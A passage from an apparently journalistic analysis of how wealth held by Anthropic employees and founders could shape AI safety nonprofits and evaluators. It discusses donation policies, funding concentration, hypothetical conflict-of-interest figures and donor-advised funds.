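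The trouble is most acute for groups that evaluate AI companies. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 to recommend that large developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and specified that the reviewers should have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do this. Transformer found that the nonprofits' policies differ widely:

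- METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It says that it is usually stricter than this in practice.
- Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on donations from the companies' employees.

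So far there is little evidence that company wealth has silenced anyone. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". That may be why, but the funder could equally have refused because it thinks the group's methods don't work or because its main donor, Moskovitz, dislikes controversy. He gave controversy as a reason when he cut other grants in 2024.

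Unlike most critiques, the March essay made predictions for the next five years: wealth from Anthropic would supply over 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding, groups that recommend binding limits on AI would grow more slowly than the field, and METR would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic. The first would show that nonprofits depend on this money, but not that the dependence has any effect. The second is a useful test. The third is nearly useless, because METR turns down much of this money and could grow more slowly for that reason alone.

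### Thousands of donors, one share price

Employees at Anthropic disagree with one another, and several thousand donors may support more varied work than one foundation does. On paper, their money would be much less concentrated than current funding. Suppose the founders split their $112 billion equally, about 2,650 employees split the other $66 billion equally, and everyone gives the same share to AI safety. The Herfindahl index of that money would be about 0.06, the same as if it came from 18 equal funders. AI safety philanthropy in 2026 is about as concentrated as if it came from three.

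But the index measures how money is divided among its owners, and these owners all hold the same stock, work for the same company and hear the same arguments from colleagues. If that pushes most of them in one direction, adding another thousand owners won't make their views more diverse.

Some evidence suggests that employees don't all share their company's views. Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Employees like these might well fund research that their employers would dislike.

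Carlsmith still accepted shares, after weighing the conflict of interest against what he could do with the money for charity and for his family. Another Anthropic employee wrote that he had never noticed his shares affecting his advice, even when he recommended something that would cost the company money. A reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed, and said that his colleagues, his status and his wish not to hurt anyone's feelings probably biased him far more than the shares did. If so, selling the shares would leave the larger biases in place.

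Refusing the money has drawbacks too. METR's policy makes its reports more believable, but a less careful evaluator can take the donations METR declines and grow faster. A group that turns down donations from AI company employees may also have to go back to Coefficient Giving for most of its budget, the dependence that Cremer and Kemp complained about. The donors also know the industry. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's staff using their wealth to improve it.

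As a compromise, advisers suggest that an employee give to a fund at Coefficient Giving, Longview or Astralis and let its staff choose the recipients, who then needn't worry about pleasing that employee. This works best if the donor gives irrevocably and has no say afterwards. A donor who can stop contributing next year still has some influence over staff who want their fund to keep growing.

Advisers could also concentrate funding decisions if most of the new donors chose Coefficient Giving to advise them. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, said in July 2026 that he didn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", and that there was plenty of room for others. Whether he is right depends on how many of these busy engineers want to choose grants themselves.

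### Who has something to lose

Any donor can lose an argument when research contradicts their views, but a donor who owns shares in an AI company may also lose money. How much this matters varies greatly among shareholders, as the hypothetical figures below illustrate.

Suppose that a $1 million grant to a group of critics raises the chance of a strict new law by one in 10,000, and that the law would halve Anthropic's share price. Each shareholder's expected loss is then the value of the holding × 0.0001 × 0.5:

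| Shareholder | Holding | Expected loss from the grant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employee | $5 million | $250 |
| Average founder | $20 billion | $1 million |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $3.5 million |

No sensible employee would turn down a good proposal to save $250, but a founder's expected loss is as large as the grant. The founders' pledges don't remove this conflict, because $800,000 of the $1 million would come out of their promised donations. A founder who wanted nothing for himself could still ask how many malaria nets that money would have bought. Preventing a catastrophe would matter far more than the nets, but he has a strong incentive to doubt that the law would prevent one.

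The insiders' argument about financial interest applies mainly to the founders, the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation. For ordinary employees, the older problem of selection is more serious. People who think building advanced AI is reckless seldom apply to Anthropic, and those who join usually think its approach is at least defensible. Their donations would tend to favour that approach even if they had sold all their shares.

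The two kinds of donor should also object to different research. Someone who believes in Anthropic's approach should resist a general pause but welcome a rigorous test of whether Claude is safe, since the approach depends on such tests. Someone protecting a fortune should object to the test if it might embarrass Anthropic alone, but much less to rules that bind its competitors equally. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is consistent with either motive, because a sincere believer in regulation and a shrewd shareholder could both support safeguards for the whole industry. Anthropic has likewise said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

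Grantees, however, have to guess how donors will react. A small evaluator with 300 donors at Anthropic can risk offending one of them, but a damning report on Claude might offend a hundred in the same week. Fearing that, its director could soften the report even if ninety of the hundred would have admired it. Colleagues of Cremer and Kemp similarly guessed in 2021 that funders would react badly to criticism, and the funders who replied in public said this was wrong.

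Selling the shares before giving the money away would remove much of the financial conflict. Most employees should be able to do this from spring 2027, and the founders by November 2027, although founders who kept their say over the controlling share would still have a reason to defend the company. If the OpenAI Foundation's grantees found that OpenAI's systems were too dangerous to release, the foundation could use its power over the board to act on the finding, but doing so might wipe out a large part of its own endowment.
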